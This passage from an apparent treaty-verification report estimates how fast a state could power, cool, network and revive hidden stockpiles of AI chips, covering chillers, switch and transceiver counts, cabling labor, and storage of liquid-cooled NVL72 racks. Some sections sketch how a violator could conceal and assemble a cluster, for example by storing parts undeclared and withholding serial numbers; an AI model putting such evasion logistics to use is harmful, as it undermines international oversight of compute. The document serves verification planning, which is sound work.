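Outside the hall, chillers or cooling towers remove the heat from the loop. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator and uses fans to blow the heat into the open air. It needs little water and arrives as a finished unit, but it uses a lot of electricity. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating part of the water, which takes less electricity but requires more construction and a steady water supply. Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so towers that removed all 140 megawatts of heat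 would evaporate roughly 5,000 tonnes a day.

| Cooling requirement | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from computing equipment | 1.4 MW | 14 MW | 140 MW |
| Water flow for a 10°C rise | 33 kg/s | 330 kg/s | 3,300 kg/s |
| Air-cooled chillers, without spares | 1 | 9 | 83 |
| Or water evaporated in cooling towers | 50 t/day | 500 t/day | 5,000 t/day |

The figure of 83 chillers is based on 1.7 megawatts each, the average at Colossus 2. xAI installed 119 chillers there within 24 weeks of acquiring the warehouse, or about five a week. At that pace, installing 83 would take just under four months, close to the time xAI took to build all of Colossus 1 with rented cooling. That pace includes time spent preparing the site, so installation alone may be faster.

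A fair estimate for powering and cooling 100,000 H100s is four to eight months, the time xAI's two conversions took, if the converted site has enough grid power and all its equipment is in storage. A cluster of 10,000 needs about nine chillers and a tenth of the pipes and cables, and might take two to four months. A cluster of 1,000 could run on a single chiller and a few standard transformers, so one or two months seems enough. The estimates for the two smaller sizes are less certain because they are based on the quantity of equipment rather than on builds with known dates.

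### Amazon's racks in warehouses

In October 2026, the news site Business Insider reported that Amazon, a very capable company, had chips but not the power to run them, which comes close to a natural experiment. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion of NVIDIA's GB300 racks in August through a process it called Early Rack Receipt. Internal emails from that month projected another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future.

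Ekonomim's *Amazon milyarlarca dolarlık yapay zeka sistemini aldı ancak çalıştıramıyor* reports that Amazon had usually taken ownership of finished racks when they reached a data center, but a new process let it do so earlier, before the site was ready. Some sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity to run them, so finished equipment went to intermediate warehouses. At least one Amazon team had no clear way to move its incoming racks into data centers, according to Infobae.

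These sums would buy a very large cluster. Tom's Hardware has estimated that a fully equipped rack costs about $3 million, so $5 billion buys roughly 1,700 racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and can require up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK. One month's deliveries would then contain about 120,000 GPUs and need almost 240 megawatts, not counting facility cooling. The following months would each add about 140 megawatts. If the price has risen since the estimate, the true numbers are lower.

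Amazon disputed the suggestion that it had no overall plan to deploy the racks. Its spokesperson said that the company tracks the hardware, and that keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed is "best business practice". This defense is reasonable because GB300 racks are scarce, and a company that waited for every building to be ready could lose its place in the queue.

Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* points out that the $5 billion is what Amazon expected to receive, not a confirmed delivery. Neither the emails nor any other public source gives the most important quantities, which are how many racks were in warehouses, what they were worth and how long they waited. If most racks waited three weeks, we would learn little about assembly time from this case, but a wait of a year would be strong evidence that power determines assembly time even for a company of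 Amazon's size and experience.

Power had already held Amazon back before the GB300 deliveries. An internal document from 2024 described transmission limits in Oregon, Ohio and Virginia that left data centers partly idle, according to Fortune (2024). Singh reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data-center developers to face a power shortfall of 32 gigawatts, or 34%, through 2028.

Larger claims about unused chips need more caution. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimated in September 2026 that chips worth $200 billion to $300 billion were in storage or without power, according to Infobae. At $3 million for 72 GPUs, that would be about 5 to 7 million GPUs. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, because it would mean that a quarter or more of them were idle.

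Amazon's difficulty only partly resembles a violator's. Amazon adds capacity every month to an already very large demand, and it can't switch off other customers' electricity, whereas a violator would need 175 megawatts only once. But Amazon could order equipment openly and choose among many sites, and it still had racks it had nowhere to install. If a state prepared only by storing the chips, its racks could have to wait too.

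### Microsoft's shortage of ready buildings

About a year earlier, Nadella complained that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in. In a fuller quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025), he also blamed the difficulty of getting "the builds done fast enough close to power". He didn't say how many chips were affected or how long they had to wait.

Documents that the Guardian reported on in August 2026 seemed to show that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed in the middle of the year, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). That looked low for a company with perhaps 10 gigawatts of data centers. Arab 48's *نقص الرقائق يثير تساؤلات بشأن توسع الشركات في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that experts the Guardian consulted calculated that 10 gigawatts could hold about 6.4 million GPUs. Microsoft rejected the conclusions,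 saying they rested on false assumptions, but didn't specify which figures were wrong.

According to a later Bloomberg report, which 李 summarizes in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, only about 2 of Microsoft's roughly 12 gigawatts serve AI chips, and the rest is for general computing. This explains much of the gap. Two gigawatts for 2.2 million accelerators is about 0.9 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a mix that includes older chips. The Guardian's comparison is therefore weak evidence of a large stock of chips without power, or of large buildings without chips.

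One detail in the documents fits Nadella's complaint better. Arab 48 reports that Microsoft had installed fewer than half a million NVIDIA Blackwell chips, while market estimates had assumed it owned nearly a million. Some of the difference could be chips in storage, but the market estimates could also be too high.

The same coverage gives a reason to distrust announcements of finished capacity. Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, pointed out that a facility can have electrical power available and still not be ready to compute. Nadella said in April 2026 that the Wisconsin site had started work, but satellite images suggested that only part of it was running, and Microsoft later acknowledged that the site was not fully in service.

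Microsoft's shortage of buildings was due partly to the time it takes to obtain power and partly to its own decisions. In early 2025 it paused some data-center projects because its finance chief feared building too much, and many executives later regretted it, according to 李.

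## What does it take to network the chips?

Chips in a building with power and cooling still need a network before they can train one model together. For 100,000 H100s, a full-speed network takes about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links. Some of these parts were hard to buy in 2026, so the delay depends mainly on whether the violator already has them.

### What the chips exchange

The simplest way to divide the work of training is data parallelism, in which each chip holds a copy of the whole model and exchanges only gradients with the others. This fails for the largest models because they don't fit on one chip. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that training a model with 1.8 trillion weights takes up to 10.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a copy that size must be split across at least 135 of them.

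Tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism are two common ways to split a copy of the model across chips. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips, which must exchange activations, the intermediate results of the computation, many times per step. Developers usually keep this traffic inside a server, on the scale-up network. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few layers, and each chip passes its activations to the next. It sends less data than tensor parallelism but more than data parallelism. Large training runs generally combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism.

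A rough calculation shows why the links between servers must be fast. Suppose 1,024 GPUs share each copy of this model, so each GPU holds the gradients for about 1.8 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, that is 3.5 gigabytes. The standard method of adding up gradients across the copies makes each GPU send about twice this amount, or 7 gigabytes, in every step. A link of 400 gigabits per second, the usual speed for an H100, carries that in 0.14 seconds. If each step takes two seconds of computing, the exchange lengthens it by at most 7%, and by less if the GPUs send some gradients while still computing others.

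The same exchange would take 56 seconds over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second, and the GPUs would be idle more than 95% of the time. The distributed training that Scher and Thiergart warn about would have to exchange gradients far less often.

### Network cards, switches and cables

In a large H100 cluster, each GPU normally has its own network card. Kennedy counted nine 400-gigabit-per-second links on each server at Colossus, eight for the GPUs and one that connects the host processors to a separate network. A cable runs from each GPU's card to a leaf switch, a box that forwards data between its ports. Spine switches connect the leaf switches, and the largest networks have a third tier of core switches above the spine.

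The cables are copper or optical fiber. Copper is cheaper, cooler and more reliable, but Patel and Nishball put its reach at less than 3 meters, enough for connections within a rack or to the next one. The *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) from Hot Chips, a chip-industry conference, gives only about 1 meter for plain copper cables in recent systems. Fiber reaches much farther but needs a plug-in module at each end, called an optical transceiver, to turn electrical signals into light and back. The cheaper "multi-mode" transceivers work up to about 50 meters. "Single-mode" transceivers have a reach of 500 meters to 2 kilometers but can cost 2.5 times as much. A cluster with more than 1,500 racks will probably need many single-mode transceivers.

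### How many GPUs a network can connect

In a non-blocking network, all GPUs can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever GPUs they are sending it to. Each leaf switch must therefore have as much capacity towards the spine as towards the GPUs. If it has k ports, it serves k/2 GPUs and has k/2 links to the spine, one to each of k/2 spine switches. A spine switch also has k ports, so it can connect to at most k leaf switches. The largest network with two tiers is then:

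**k leaf switches × k/2 GPUs = k²/2 GPUs**

In a network with three tiers, the spine switches must keep half of their ports for links to the core. Each one can then reach only k/2 leaf switches. The result is a block of k/2 leaf switches and k/2 spine switches that serves k²/4 GPUs. Each core switch connects once to every block and has k ports, so there can be at most k blocks:

**k blocks × k²/4 GPUs = k³/4 GPUs**

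| Ports per switch | Largest network with two tiers | Largest network with three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 GPUs | 65,536 GPUs |
| 128 | 8,192 GPUs | 524,288 GPUs |

Patel and Nishball give the same limit of 65,536 GPUs for NVIDIA's 64-port InfiniBand switches. InfiniBand is a type of network built for supercomputers. The newer Ethernet switches that xAI used at Colossus have 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second, so three tiers are enough for 100,000 GPUs.

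### Counting the parts

Each tier of a non-blocking network adds one link per GPU, so N GPUs need 2N links with two tiers and 3N with three. A link from a GPU to a leaf switch uses one switch port, and a link between two switches uses two. The switches therefore need 3N ports with two tiers and 5N with three. Dividing by k, the number of ports per switch, gives the number of switches.

With 128-port switches, a network for 8,192 GPUs works out to 192 switches and 16,384 links. A network for 100,000 GPUs works out to about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links.

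The formulas agree with published designs. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* connects 8,192 GPUs through 64-port switches, which requires three tiers. It lists 256 leaf, 256 spine and 128 core switches, for a total of 640, which equals 5N/k, and 8,192 cables in each tier. Meta's Research SuperCluster, an older system with 16,000 GPUs, has 2,000 switches and 48,000 links, according to the technical blog BestHub. That is three links per GPU, and the number of switches matches the formula if each has 40 ports.

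The number of switches varies by design. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a design for 8,192 GPUs that uses 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches.

A cluster needs two transceivers per link if every link is optical and every module serves one link. It can need fewer, because many switches take twin-port modules, which serve two links each, and copper can replace fiber between a GPU and a leaf switch in the same rack.

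| Part | 8,192 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | 2 | 3 |
| Switches with 128 ports | 192 | 3,900 |
| Links | 16,384 | 300,000 |
| Transceivers, if each serves one link | 32,768 | 600,000 |
| Transceivers, with twin-port modules in the switches | 20,480 | 350,000 |
| The same, with copper between GPUs and leaf switches | 8,192 | 200,000 |

All the figures in the table are calculated, and the middle estimate of 350,000 transceivers is reasonable for 100,000 H100s. Patel and Nishball count one transceiver per GPU at the GPU end of a 98,304-GPU cluster. They note that some servers use twin-port modules at this end too, which halves that number.

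The table covers only the network that the GPUs use to exchange results. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes three smaller ones, one for storage and two for managing the machines. For a system of 127 servers, NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists 48 switches for the GPU network and another 16 for storage.

Newer chips need a similar number of switches for the same computing power. A published Cisco design for NVIDIA's GB300 racks uses 256 leaf and 72 spine switches for up to 4,608 GPUs, or about 14 GPUs per switch, compared with 43 in the 8,192-GPU network above. But if a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, like the earlier GB200, that is about 35 H100-equivalents per switch. According to SemiAnalysis, the 5,184 copper cables that connect the 72 GPUs inside a GB200 rack don't reduce the number of transceivers between racks.

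Newer switches could make a bigger difference. IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom's Open Ethernet Fabric* reports that Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip can support networks with about 128,000 connections. A switch with this chip can have 512 ports at 200 gigabits per second, and two tiers of these switches reach 131,072 connections by the formula above. Two of these networks side by side would give each of 100,000 H100s its usual 400 gigabits per second, using about 1,200 switches instead of 3,900.

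### Cheaper networks

A violator short of parts could accept a slower network, which usually means fewer links at the top. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, with eight "islands" that are non-blocking inside but connected to each other at only a seventh of the internal speed. The same ratio in the 100,000-GPU network would reduce the switches from 3,900 to about 2,600, the links from 300,000 to about 214,000, and the transceivers by about a quarter.

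Training may slow only slightly, because the GPUs can add up gradients inside each island before sending anything to the others. Suppose each island has about 7,000 GPUs and holds seven copies of the 1.8-trillion-weight model. The whole gradient exchange then takes about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.14, which lengthens a two-second step by 5% at most. This estimate assumes only gradients cross between islands. A developer who had to split a single copy of the model across islands would lose more speed.

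Some companies save even more. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm connects its InfiniBand islands through the ordinary Ethernet network that also loads the training data, and that Google connects its largest groups of TPUs in a similar way. A violator might therefore need full-speed equipment only within each island and could use a building's existing network for the rest, if that network had enough capacity. The risk is that traffic between islands competes with the loading of training data, so one delayed server can hold up all the others.

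Older 64-port switches would also work, but a non-blocking network of them for 100,000 GPUs would need a fourth tier and about a third more transceivers. Patel and Nishball propose a cheaper version with four islands of 24,576 GPUs and less bandwidth in the top tier. This version would still need roughly twice as many switches as the 128-port design. InfiniBand has one speed advantage, because its switches can add up gradients, which in theory doubles the effective bandwidth.

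The cable layout also affects how long installation takes. NVIDIA recommends a "rail-optimized" layout, in which the eight GPUs in a server connect to eight different leaf switches. This gives each GPU a short path to more of the others, which helps with models that send data between all of them. But the cables can be up to 50 meters long, and Patel and Nishball call installing them extremely time-consuming. Alternatively, the leaf switch can go in the same rack as its GPUs and connect to them with copper. The factory can then install and test these connections, so racks stored this way would already have a third of the cluster's links in place.

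Companies rarely publish how much a cheaper network slows down a frontier training run. The closest public figures come from NVIDIA, which sells networking equipment. It says that its equipment at Colossus maintained 95% of the possible data throughput, while standard Ethernet would reach only 60%. Even if these figures are accurate, training would slow down by much less than the difference in throughput. In the two-second example, exchanging gradients would take 0.23 seconds instead of 0.15, which makes each step about 4% longer. Other traffic would add to the loss, but a violator could probably accept it in return for starting months earlier.

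### Buying the parts in 2026

The scarcest parts are the lasers inside the transceivers. Their makers use indium phosphide, a semiconductor that few factories can process on a large scale. James (2026) reports in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, have most of the world's capacity, and that Lumentum's output was 30% below what its customers needed. In October 2026, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said its products were sold out through early 2029 and that new capacity takes three to five years to build, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. Lumentum expected to leave about 70% of demand for some products unmet until the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI光通訊缺貨看不到盡頭 Lumentum產能訂滿至2029年初*.

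莊 points out in *光通訊成AI新瓶頸* that Hurlston has an interest in describing the shortage as long. The same article cites an April forecast by the research firm LightCounting that the transceiver shortage would gradually ease by the end of 2026. There was little sign of this by late November, when *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described indium phosphide supply as tightly constrained.

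A single cluster, however, needs only a small share of the world's transceivers. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) forecast that manufacturers would ship nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 gigabits per second or faster in 2026. The switches in the 100,000-GPU network would need about 250,000 twin-port modules of this kind, which is 0.4% of that total, or about a day and a half of world output.

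A government could therefore get enough transceivers if it had manufacturers on its territory and could order them to serve it first. China is in the best position to do this. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by 聯合新聞網, believes Lumentum and Coherent could not fill the gap if Innolight and other Chinese suppliers left the market. But Chinese module makers also need lasers, some of which may come from abroad.

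A state without such manufacturers would have to wait like other customers. RETN, a network operator, reported that typical lead times for optical networking equipment had grown from about three months to 12–15 months, and to 18 months or more for some orders, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). RETN buys equipment mainly for long-distance networks, so these figures are only a rough guide to lead times for data-center transceivers.

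Switches seem to be easier to get. Arista, one of the largest makers, warned of wafer shortages and lead times beyond 52 weeks, according to Fierce Network's *'AI tailwind' keeps Arista at No. 1 spot in data center switching*. By August 2026 it was reporting significant improvements, but its chief executive expected the industry's shortages of memory and other chips to last until 2028, according to Network World's *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (2026). Waits for general-purpose data-center switches are shorter, at roughly three to nine months, up from one or two months in mid-2025.

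Fiber is also in short supply worldwide, but this would hardly affect one cluster. Asianet Newsable's *GLW, VZ, COHR In Focus As AI Fiber Shortage Drives Prices Higher* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that demand in 2026 would reach 577 million fiber-kilometers, 180 million more than supply. Manufacturers' stocks had fallen from four months' worth to one. ITmedia's *「光ファイバー価格が最大5倍超」、AIデータセンター建設ラッシュが招く“供給危機* (2026) explains that a kilometer of cable with 100 glass strands counts as 100 fiber-kilometers. If the 300,000 links average 50 meters and use eight strands each, the cluster needs 120,000 fiber-kilometers, or 0.02% of the year's demand.

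As a rough estimate from these figures, a violator who had to order every part on the open market in 2026 might wait 6 to 15 months for the complete set, with the transceivers probably arriving last. That could be longer than the 4 to 8 months needed to power and cool a converted site.

### How long the cabling takes

Colossus gives a rough idea of the work involved. According to Kennedy, workers there cut each fiber to length, fitted its connectors and labeled it. xAI went from the first rack to 100,000 GPUs in about 61 days. If its workers made all 300,000 links in that time, they averaged about 4,900 a day. They may have laid some fiber before the first rack arrived, which would make the true rate lower.

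xAI hasn't published the size of the crew, so the amount of labor is an estimate. Assume that each link takes a worker 20 to 30 minutes, including laying the cable, fitting and cleaning the connectors, plugging them in and testing the link. The 300,000 links then take 100,000 to 150,000 hours. Working ten hours a day, 160 to 250 people could finish in 61 days. For 8,192 GPUs, a crew of 25 would need three to five weeks. Factory-made cable bundles would reduce these figures, and an inexperienced crew would increase them.

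A government could probably find a few hundred technicians it trusts. At a converted site, they could lay most of the cable while others install the power and cooling, so the network should add little to the total time if the parts are in storage. At a prepared site, the crew only has to connect the GPUs to the leaf switches. Those connections are about a third of the links and would take 33,000 to 50,000 hours of work for 100,000 GPUs.

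### Would a violator have stored the network parts?

Someone who stores chips doesn't necessarily have the network parts to go with them. Complete servers usually include network cards, and a rack-scale system such as the GB300 NVL72 also includes its scale-up network. But the spine and core switches are part of the data hall's network, and companies order them for a particular cluster. A state that diverted a whole cluster's equipment would probably have these switches, but one that collected its chips through many smaller purchases, or held them back from data centers that were already running, might have few or none. Long fiber cables are the least likely part to be in storage because their lengths depend on the building.

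A state that planned the violation years ahead could easily store the rest. The 350,000 transceivers would probably fit into a few shipping containers, and no one would have to declare them under an agreement that counts only AI chips. Ordinary cloud data centers also use large Ethernet switches, so a state with a big cloud industry may have thousands of these switches within its borders.

Parts from different sources don't always work together. Patel and Nishball warn that NVIDIA's Ethernet switches may not accept other companies' transceivers. Switches based on Broadcom's chips accept almost any transceiver, but their users have to adapt NCCL, the NVIDIA software that manages data exchange between GPUs. Patel and Nishball expect anyone who can afford a 100,000-GPU cluster to have enough engineers for this. Teague and colleagues similarly conclude that a motivated state could build the switching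 network for such a cluster even under water, and that maintaining its links by hand would be harder.

A cautious inspector should therefore assume that the switches and transceivers are stored with the chips. Evidence that a state obtained its chips piecemeal would justify a longer estimate, but only if the state also had no manufacturers or existing data centers that could supply the missing parts.

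## Are stored liquid-cooled racks harder to bring back than stored servers?

Rack-scale systems, which leave the factory as full, liquid-cooled cabinets, are harder to put back into service than servers, mainly because each cabinet needs up to 142 kilowatts of power and a steady flow of coolant. At a site built for them, the difference is small, and they may even be faster to install. A hidden stock of NVIDIA chips from 2024 or earlier would consist mostly of eight-GPU servers, but a newer one may contain rack-scale systems, such as those Amazon kept in warehouses.

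### Eight GPUs or 72

The DGX B300, a recent eight-GPU server from NVIDIA, weighs 168 kg, or 208 kg in its box. A few people can move it with a pallet truck and a small lift. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), a presentation by the reseller M Computers, describes it as air-cooled and lists its power as about 14.5 kilowatts. NVIDIA's reference design puts four of these servers in a standard rack, which needs about 56 kilowatts. A site with weaker power or cooling can put fewer in each rack. Some eight-GPU servers, including those at Colossus, are liquid-cooled and share some of the larger racks' difficulties.

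The GB300 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one scale-up network. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, the cabinet holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine switch trays with two switch chips each. Every GPU has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, so all 72 GPUs can exchange data at full speed. The links run through a copper backplane, a set of cable cartridges at the rear of the cabinet. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes the connectors as "blind-mate", which means they join when a technician slides a tray into place.

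Up to eight power shelves turn the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, and a metal rail called a bus bar carries it to the trays. Coolant removes about 90% of the heat, and fans remove the rest. The coolant flows through vertical pipes at the rear of the rack, called manifolds, to cold plates that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant and transfers its heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids.

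| | DGX B300 server | GB300 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one scale-up network | 8 | 72 |
| Power | About 14.5 kW | Up to 142 kW |
| Weight | 168 kg | About 1,360 kg |
| Cooling | Air | About 90% liquid, 10% air |
| Units for 100,000 GPUs | 12,500 | 1,389 |
| Power for 100,000 GPUs | 181 MW | 197 MW |

The last two rows are calculations from the manufacturer's and reseller's figures. The rack's weight comes from *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a marketing blog post by the installer Introl. Lenovo, which sells its own version of the rack, gives a normal maximum of 135 kilowatts and peaks of up to 155, so 1,389 racks could need 188 to 215 megawatts. The older GB200 version draws about 120 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. None of these totals includes the scale-out network, storage or the building's cooling.

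Servers and racks thus need similar amounts of power for the same number of GPUs, but a rack needs all its power and cooling in one place. Since a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, a violator who wanted the computing speed of 100,000 H100s would need only about 556 racks and 79 megawatts.

The racks also need coolant distribution units, and a state that stored only the racks might not have any. Assuming each unit can remove 1.3 megawatts of heat, which is reasonable for a large one, 1,389 racks need about 140 units and 556 racks need about 55.

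### Returning a rack to service

The first difficulty is the rack's weight. The trays, management switches and empty cabinet in Lenovo's specifications add up to about 880 kg without the power shelves, backplane and manifolds, so Introl's figure of 1,360 kg is plausible. The cabinet covers 0.64 square meters, so the load is about 2.1 tonnes per square meter. A ground-level concrete floor in a factory can usually carry this, but a raised floor or an upper story may need reinforcement. Technicians also have to anchor the cabinet so that it can't tip when someone pulls out a tray.

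Next they connect the power shelves and coolant hoses. In Lenovo's version each shelf has its own 60-amp cable, so 1,389 racks of eight shelves need about 11,000 power connections. Lenovo specifies a coolant flow of 59 liters per minute per rack if the coolant arrives at 25°C, but 177 if it arrives at 45°C, with eight times the pressure drop. A site that uses warmer coolant therefore needs less chiller capacity but stronger pumps.

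Before filling a rack, technicians normally pressurize its empty pipes with gas and watch for a drop in pressure. Every compute and switch tray has at least two quick-disconnect couplings, one on a coolant inlet and one on an outlet. That makes at least 54 per rack, or 75,000 in 1,389 racks, and any of them could leak. The GB300's leak sensors, in the trays and in the rack, only detect coolant that has already escaped.

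The wrong coolant can corrode the metals or let bacteria grow and clog the narrow channels in the cold plates. Lenovo allows deionized water with an antimicrobial agent, or PG25, a mixture of water and about 25% propylene glycol. At a new or converted site, builders also have to flush dirt and metal particles out of the new pipes before connecting any racks.

Technicians also need to turn on the equipment in the right order. In its user guide for the GB200 version, NVIDIA (2025) tells operators to start the power shelves, management switches and control software, then the switch trays, and only then the compute trays. If the compute trays start before the scale-up network is ready, they may need a restart.

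A rack that has spent years in storage will have old firmware, the built-in software that controls each component. Racks bought at different times may have different versions, so technicians must install compatible ones. They then test the internal links by measuring how fast the GPUs exchange data across trays. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 list several such tests, including all-reduce, the operation that adds up gradients during training. Each rack has 1,296 links, 18 for each of its 72 GPUs, so 1,389 racks have about 1.8 million. Software can test many racks at once, but people have to fix the faults it finds.

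Lenovo's product guide lists the equipment for filling and servicing a rack but not how long the work takes. Introl says installing one rack's fiber takes 2.8 hours. This seems possible only with ready-made cables or several workers, because 72 links at 20 to 30 minutes each would take one person at least 24 hours.

Suppose a crew of four needs one ten-hour day to position a rack, connect its power and coolant, check it for leaks, fill it and start the tests, which can run overnight. Twenty-five crews, or 100 people, would finish 1,389 racks in 56 days or 556 racks in 22 days, not counting the time to connect fiber between racks. This rough estimate suggests that a government could find enough labor. A crew working on DGX B300 servers would have to unpack, mount and connect nine a day to install chips at the same rate.

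### What storage does to a rack

Lenovo ships new liquid-cooled racks without coolant and fills the pipes with pressurized nitrogen, which keeps out moisture and oxygen. In this state, a rack tolerates temperatures from −40 to 70°C. If the pressure has fallen after years in storage, a seal has probably leaked, and air may have entered the pipes.

Racks that have already run in a data center are harder to store because someone has to drain them first. Water left in a cold plate can corrode it, or freeze and burst it, so Lenovo sets a lower temperature limit of 5°C for a rack containing deionized water. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* gives 10°C as the limit for the coolant mixture PG25, which may be a misprint for −10°C, roughly the temperature at which PG25 freezes. The service tools listed in Lenovo's *Installation guidelines* include a drain kit, a nitrogen cylinder and covers for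 the backplane connectors, so technicians who have them can empty a used rack and protect its contacts. A state that pulled racks out of a running data center in a hurry might not do this carefully.

Damp air and corrosive gases can damage a stored rack's electronics. Lenovo specifies 20 to 80% humidity, without condensation, for a running rack. It also limits corrosive gases to levels that corrode copper and silver by no more than 200 ångströms per month, which the air in an unfiltered warehouse near the sea or a chemical plant might exceed. Sealed packaging with a drying agent prevents most of this damage, for racks and servers alike. A rack that comes out of a cold warehouse must also warm up before anyone turns it on, or water will condense on its circuit boards.

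Some parts age even in good conditions:

- Rubber seals in the couplings can harden or stay compressed, so they no longer close tightly. Air-cooled servers don't have this problem.
- Coin-cell batteries, which keep a computer's clock and some settings, run down after roughly ten years. They are cheap to replace, but 1,389 racks have 25,000 compute trays for someone to open.
- Capacitors in power supplies can deteriorate after several years without voltage. A rack with eight shelves has 48 power supplies.
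- Flash drives slowly lose data without power, so operators may have to reinstall the software on them.

A violator with spares can replace most of these parts. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to at least 2% of those in use, for quick repairs. For 1,389 racks, that means about 500 compute trays and 250 switch trays. A violator without spares could take that many trays from about 28 of its racks and lose only 2% of its computing power.

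A violator probably couldn't get support from the manufacturers. NVIDIA includes three years of hardware and software support with its GB300 system, and Lenovo's warranty is also three years, so either could expire while a rack was in storage. Lenovo also requires the rack's serial number before it provides support, and a violator would be unlikely to want to reveal it.

Nobody knows how many racks would fail after long storage. Lenovo's guide gives temperature limits but no maximum storage time, and it reports no tests of racks stored for years. The first GB200 racks reached customers only around the end of 2024, so none has been stored for five years. Accelerated aging tests could help estimate the failure rate, but they would have to cover the complete rack, including its seals and backplane. Until such results are public, a cautious inspector should assume that carefully stored racks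 mostly work. If storage added two hours of work per rack for repairs, retests and firmware, the 25 crews would need only 11 more days for all 1,389 racks.

### Early NVL72 failures

Even new racks caused trouble at first. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody, including the most advanced AI companies and cloud providers, had yet completed a large training run on GB200 NVL72 racks. Companies were still using H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for their largest runs.

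The copper backplane was a particular problem because it remained unreliable even after an extensive burn-in, in which operators run new hardware under heavy load to expose weak parts. Operators also complained that the tools for finding backplane faults were poor. Patel and Nishball wanted NVIDIA to make the companies that build the racks test them more strictly before handing them over. A backplane fault can also affect more GPUs than a server fault. If technicians have to shut down the whole cabinet to replace a cable cartridge, 72 GPUs stop working instead of the eight in a server.

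These problems had probably eased by 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Patel and Nishball thought the GB200's introduction was only slightly slower than that of earlier generations, and they expected much better software by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, xAI brought its cluster of about 110,000 GB200s online in October 2025. IBTimes UK reported in 2026 that Amazon expected to receive billions of dollars' worth of GB300 racks. Amazon probably wouldn't buy so many racks if they couldn't do useful work, but its customers may use them mostly to run finished models, which is less demanding than a large training run. The GB300's tests across several trays also suggest that the diagnostic tools have improved. However, we can't tell from orders and software lists how often backplanes still fail.

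Hidden racks stored since early 2025 would have missed later repairs and firmware updates, and their owner might not discover the weak backplanes until installation. H100 servers of the same age would be safer, because companies had already completed frontier training runs on H100s.

Returning a stored rack to service should involve much the same steps for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, whether or not its backplane proves more reliable. SemiAnalysis's parts list for the Vera Rubin NVL72 again includes a cabled backplane, cold plates, quick-disconnect couplings and manifolds.

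### Factory-tested racks at a liquid-cooled site

Racks may well be faster to install than servers, because the factory has already mounted the trays and connected them to one another, to the bus bar and to the manifolds. Lenovo tests the completed rack and claims that customers can deploy it directly. NVIDIA claims more broadly in its marketing that systems of this kind prevent "lengthy cluster integration delays". Customers do receive racks in this form. The cloud company CoreWeave received its first GB300 racks from Dell already integrated, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*.

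The saving is limited, because most of the on-site cabling joins racks to one another. Each GPU still needs its connection to the scale-out network, and the factory can't install fiber that runs across a hall. An eight-GPU server also arrives with its scale-up network in place. A rack mainly saves the work of mounting nine separate servers and connecting their power and management cables.

Before these racks were widely used, Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) also warned in *GB200 Hardware Architecture* that the racks were not plug-and-play, because customers could choose among dozens of versions. A violator who collected racks from several owners might find that some needed different hoses, power cables or coolant, though buying identical racks for one site would avoid this problem.

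Recent builds give the argument some support. At Colossus 1, xAI installed servers with about 1,600 H100s a day, although these too came in factory-built liquid-cooled racks. At Colossus 2, the three months from the first racks to a working cluster imply about 17 NVL72 racks a day, with the computing speed of roughly 3,000 H100s. At Abilene, about 50,000 GB200s in three months is only eight racks a day, or 1,400 H100-equivalents. At the Colossus 2 and Abilene rates, 556 racks would take 5 to 10 weeks. All of these builders had new hardware and the manufacturers' help, and the rates may reflect deliveries more than labor. Still, nothing in the rates suggests that rack-scale systems take longer to install for the same computing speed.

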